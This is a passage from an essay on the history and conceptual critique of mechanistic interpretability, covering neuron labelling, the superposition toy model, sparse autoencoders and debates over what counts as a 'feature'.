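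The scoring method could hardly detect such errors. It used ten passages, five that made the neuron fire strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the five random passages have a 0.5% chance of exposing the mistake. Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons do what their explanations suggest. They gave the model prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about a different year. If the model relied on the neuron for the year, its answer should have changed to match. They found no evidence that the model used the neurons this way.

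Some of the low scores are due to a poor explainer rather than to the choice of neurons as the unit. OpenAI found that people wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, and that stronger models wrote better ones than weaker models. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) and *NeuronScope* (2026) keep the neuron as the unit but give it several descriptions, and both report better results than methods that give it only one. Arora and colleagues dispute that neurons are a worse unit than SAE latents.

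Bills and colleagues also worked with the concept. They thank Chris Olah and Anthropic's interpretability team for discussions, and OpenAI's summary names polysemantic neurons as a limitation. Researchers who had given up on neurons and were searching for directions later came to depend on the automated labelling tool that Bills and colleagues had built, although the two projects are supposed to be opposites. An SAE produces far more latents than anyone can read, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applies automated labelling to latents instead of neurons. By its estimate, the Gemma Scope dictionaries alone would need tens of millions of explanations.

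Atkinson and Feucht conclude from this work that the hard parts of interpretability are "primarily conceptual", since nobody knows which units to interpret or what form an interpretation should take. Their conclusion seems right, but it took a large data-collection project and an audit of that project to show how poorly the obvious unit and form worked.

### What the toy model added

Cataloguing neurons contributed more than the claim that it had stalled implies. Neurons that respond to several unrelated features were puzzling only because Olah and colleagues had shown that some neurons respond to just one, and the same work turned up the first suggestive case of superposition. In 2023, another search through individual neurons, by Gurnee and colleagues, produced the best evidence from real language models.

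Neither the idea of superposition nor dictionary learning was new in 2022. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated that ordinary training produces superposition, stated when it does, and gave definitions that separate it from related concepts. Gurnee and colleagues still call results of this kind a "conceptual insight", then turn to questions that only experiments could answer, such as which features are in superposition and at what scale.

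This still counts as clearing up a confusion, judging by Soares's own example of Faraday and Maxwell. But the lesson is different, because researchers had an idea and lacked a version of it they could use.

It is also hard to know how much would have happened without the toy model. Atkinson and Feucht describe a 2023 project in which Singh, Hsu and colleagues had a language model label directions in BERT. The directions came from a dictionary that Yun and colleagues had learned in 2021, before the toy model existed. So one group had combined dictionary learning and automated labelling, the two main ingredients of the later programme, without needing the toy model for either. My guess is that dictionary learning would have reached large language models anyway, a year or two later and with fewer people working on it.

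### Did neuroscience lack instruments or theory?

A year after the toy model, Thomas Kwa argued for collecting more data in a LessWrong dialogue, *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). He had spent the year on a MIRI team that Soares mentored, working on deconfusion about idealised agents. He was disappointed with the output and thought the project had produced too few concrete problems to get feedback from. He accepted that confusion might be holding back interpretability, but suspected that even there researchers needed more data.

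One of his reasons was that neuroscientists had told him an instrument that could measure individual neurons would help them much more than a theoretical breakthrough. He argued that interpretability researchers already have such an instrument and are "just missing the software". He also cited the history of heredity. John von Neumann worked out from theory that hereditary information must be digital, but it took X-ray images of crystals to reveal the structure of DNA.

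Other members of the team, including Jeremy Gillen and Vivek Hebbar, defended the value of their work without discussing neuroscience. A commenter who had studied neuroscience drew the opposite lesson from it. The commenter argued that neuroscientists have collected ever finer data for a century and still understand very little, because people need theory to know which facts to collect. When the commenter once tried to find out whether the cortex runs the same algorithm everywhere, there were many papers on its structure, but nobody could say whether a difference in the density of some cell type mattered. As for DNA, Erwin Schrödinger had argued in 1944 that the hereditary molecule must be a crystal to be stable, with a structure that doesn't repeat so that it can carry information. Watson and Crick both credited him with guiding their search.

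Kwa accepted that theory guides experiment early in a field, but argued that theory has diminishing returns. He thought that a cure for cancer, for example, is more likely to come from experiments and engineering than from a unified theory.

Superposition is a good test of this disagreement because researchers in 2022 could record every activation in a network exactly, on any input, and still could not learn from the recordings why single neurons respond to unrelated features. A label for each of 307,200 neurons is like a table of cell densities in the cortex, in that nobody can tell which entries matter. This counts against the view that a good enough instrument makes theory unnecessary. Kwa could answer that a sparse autoencoder is the software that was missing, and that Yun and colleagues had written something close to it without the theory. That is a fair point about the method, though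 most people in the field adopted it because of the theory.

The toy model is also hard to classify as either clarifying concepts or collecting data, because it was an experiment. Kwa describes deconfusion as a cycle of finding two intuitions in tension, then using philosophy, mathematics and computer science to resolve the tension. The tension here, which sparsity resolves, is that a layer seems to have room for only as many features as it has dimensions, yet its neurons respond to more things than that.

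Gillen describes his own work similarly. He reports that problems looked small and easy to patch until he made a tiny, very concrete version and tried to work through it. But his models mostly stayed on paper. Elhage and colleagues could train theirs, so the results could surprise them and strangers could check those results. Kwa complained that his year at MIRI lacked this kind of feedback.

The superposition case is good evidence that conceptual work is useful when it concerns things researchers can build and run. It is much weaker evidence for conceptual work on agency or abstraction, where it is unclear what the equivalent of a five-neuron toy network would be.

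### Did the concept narrow the field too early?

A successful concept can also do harm by focusing everyone's attention on the same thing. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, has argued that toy problems, hand-picked tasks and methods that do not scale have made mechanistic interpretability relatively unproductive. He judges interpretability tools by their practical use. In an interview with Filan (2023), he discussed a benchmark that tests whether these tools can find Trojans, which are harmful behaviours that someone has deliberately planted in a network.

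The criticism about toy problems is partly fair. The main experiments of 2022 used independent features, and only in 2026 did Prieto and colleagues train the same network on word statistics from Wikipedia and find that interference can help. The method seems to have allowed this experiment three years earlier. The criticism about scale is less convincing, since dictionary learning was applied to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 in under two years. But when researchers eventually ran the practical comparisons that Casper favours, simple probes and prompts mostly beat SAEs. SAEs are therefore easiest to defend as tools for exploration, though the programme set out to achieve much more.

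Casper also objects that AI safety researchers rediscover and rename ideas from other fields. *Mech Interp*, a post on a personal blog, makes the related complaint that the field began as an offshoot of computational neuroscience and keeps rediscovering the same ideas. This is largely true of superposition, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledged when they added the sparse-coding literature to their paper. But the older work did not explain when training produces superposition, and that explanation was the part people used.

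Jake Mendel's criticism goes deeper because it concerns the content of the hypothesis. In Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, published in June 2024, he proposes that you understand an activation space if you can tell someone, in terms you both understand, enough for them to build another space that works equally well. An explanation based on superposition would list perhaps 100 million features and say that each activation vector is a sum of a few of their directions. The exact directions would hardly matter as long as they were nearly perpendicular, or at most the person would need to know which features go together.

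Mendel thinks such a copy would fail. The days of the week lie on a circle in the right order, and a copy that put them anywhere else would lose information that the model may use. Two-dimensional maps of SAE directions also show rich structure, although the hypothesis would lead us to expect a random mess. Handing over the SAE's full table of directions would be cheating, because nobody understands what is in it, so one might as well hand over the network's weights.

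His most radical suggestion is that features might be a by-product of how the space is organised. If the distance between two sentences reflected how different their meanings are, a sentence about blue boats would lie near sentences about other blue things and near sentences about other boats. A clustering algorithm would find "blue" and "boats", but only because the space is organised by distance. SAEs might succeed for the same reason.

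In a review of the post, Scherlis calls the superposition hypothesis "incompatible" with the known geometry because it assumes that directions overlap only for lack of space. That is too strong, since the 2022 paper already reported that correlated features end up in adjacent directions when space is short. Later experiments by Prieto and colleagues also count against Mendel's main example, because correlations between words were enough to put the months in a circle. Mendel had partly anticipated this reply and doubted whether anyone could understand a giant table of correlations.

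He also suspects that circles are only the easiest structures to see, and that there are many more. The evidence on this is thin. A comment under *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* quotes a description of the search for circular features, which involved looking through thousands of panels of plots. Most of the clusters did not seem obviously interesting. The commenter asks whether flat slices of spaces with up to five dimensions would reveal anything except shapes that people already recognise.

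The part of Mendel's argument that still holds is that even a perfect list of features would leave out arrangements that models compute with. The clearest example is the curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku rotates to predict line breaks. People who had learned to think of a layer as a list were slow to look for such arrangements.

They were not very slow, though. Mendel's post appeared 21 months after the toy model, and others were already publishing on circular features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists the geometry of features among the field's important problems, and its co-authors include Martin Wattenberg, who had worked on the toy model, and Casper. A vaguer concept would have been harder to criticise. Mendel could identify what superposition leaves out because Elhage and colleagues had defined it fairly clearly.

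Casper and Mendel also draw opposite conclusions about method. Mendel wants more toy models because they are the only place researchers can check an interpretation against the right answer. As precautions, he says researchers should base each toy model on a specific hypothesis about larger models, and study many different toy models instead of relying on one. Researchers took the first precaution in 2022 but largely neglected the second for some years.

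### "Superposition" and "feature" by the same standards

The concept of superposition mostly meets Soares's standard. People still make mistakes, such as treating every mixed neuron as proof of superposition, but others can correct them. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* uses counterexamples to do this, and Bhagat and colleagues used an experiment to show that a network only appeared to compute in superposition.

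The concept of a feature is often unclear. Researchers use the word for a property of the input, a direction in activation space and a latent of a sparse autoencoder, sometimes within one argument. Someone who says that Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million features may be reporting only the dictionary size that the experimenters chose. This claim is difficult to correct because nobody knows the right number, or whether there is one.

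Carnap's four criteria give a more detailed picture.

**Similarity.** The concept of superposition still covers neurons that respond to both cats and cars because the layer has too few neurons to give each feature its own. It excludes layers where two perpendicular features have merely been rotated, so that both neurons respond to both features even though there are enough neurons to separate them. This loss is acceptable, like the exclusion of whales from the concept of fish. The term "feature" was first used for things like curves and dogs' heads, and the definition by neurons in a larger network still covers these. The definition by SAE latents fits the earlier usage less well, because a latent for words beginning with S can fail to respond to "short", which is not what people meant by a feature for such words.

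Prieto and colleagues' definition of superposition is exact. It gives a yes or no for any set of features, once the tolerance and the kind of decoder are fixed. "Feature" has no comparable definition, and the candidates differ on whether to count mixtures and properties that no one understands yet. This matters for superposition because its exact definition starts from a given list of features. Two researchers will agree about a toy network, since its makers wrote the list. For a layer of Claude, they can agree on every step of the calculation and still get different answers because they started from different lists.

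**Fruitfulness.** The concept of superposition has led to several general laws about idealised networks. These laws limit how many sparse features a layer can store, set a minimum number of neurons for computing with them, and specify how rare features must be before they share a dimension. The main law about features is Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's uniqueness theorem, but real text often doesn't meet its conditions.

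A loose concept of a feature is good enough for many questions, but not for claims that depend on a count or a complete list. When the commenter who answered Kwa complained that biologists cannot even define life, Kwa replied that they know perfectly well what viruses can and cannot do, and would gain little from a sharper boundary. Similarly, Templeton and colleagues could show that a latent for scam emails changes what Claude writes without deciding what a feature is. But the claim that there are "more features than dimensions" depends on a count, and the assurance about deception that Elhage and colleagues wanted depends on a complete list.

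Carnap uses simplicity only to break ties between candidate definitions. The 2022 definition of superposition needed only a matrix that cannot be inverted, while its successor needs a tolerance, a class of decoders and, to exclude trivial cases, a packing degree. Carnap would accept the extra complexity because the simpler definition also applies to a layer that just discards a feature. The simplest candidate definition of "feature" is "a direction", and most people work with it, but the circular representation of weekdays is enough to rule it out.

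More thought alone may not fix the definition of "feature". Researchers independently know the right answer in only a few networks, so they have little to test a definition against. One of these is the network trained on Othello games. Mendel suggests making others by training a network to imitate a known Boolean circuit and working out by hand which circuit the network has learned. Researchers could then check whether an SAE's latents correspond to that circuit's variables.
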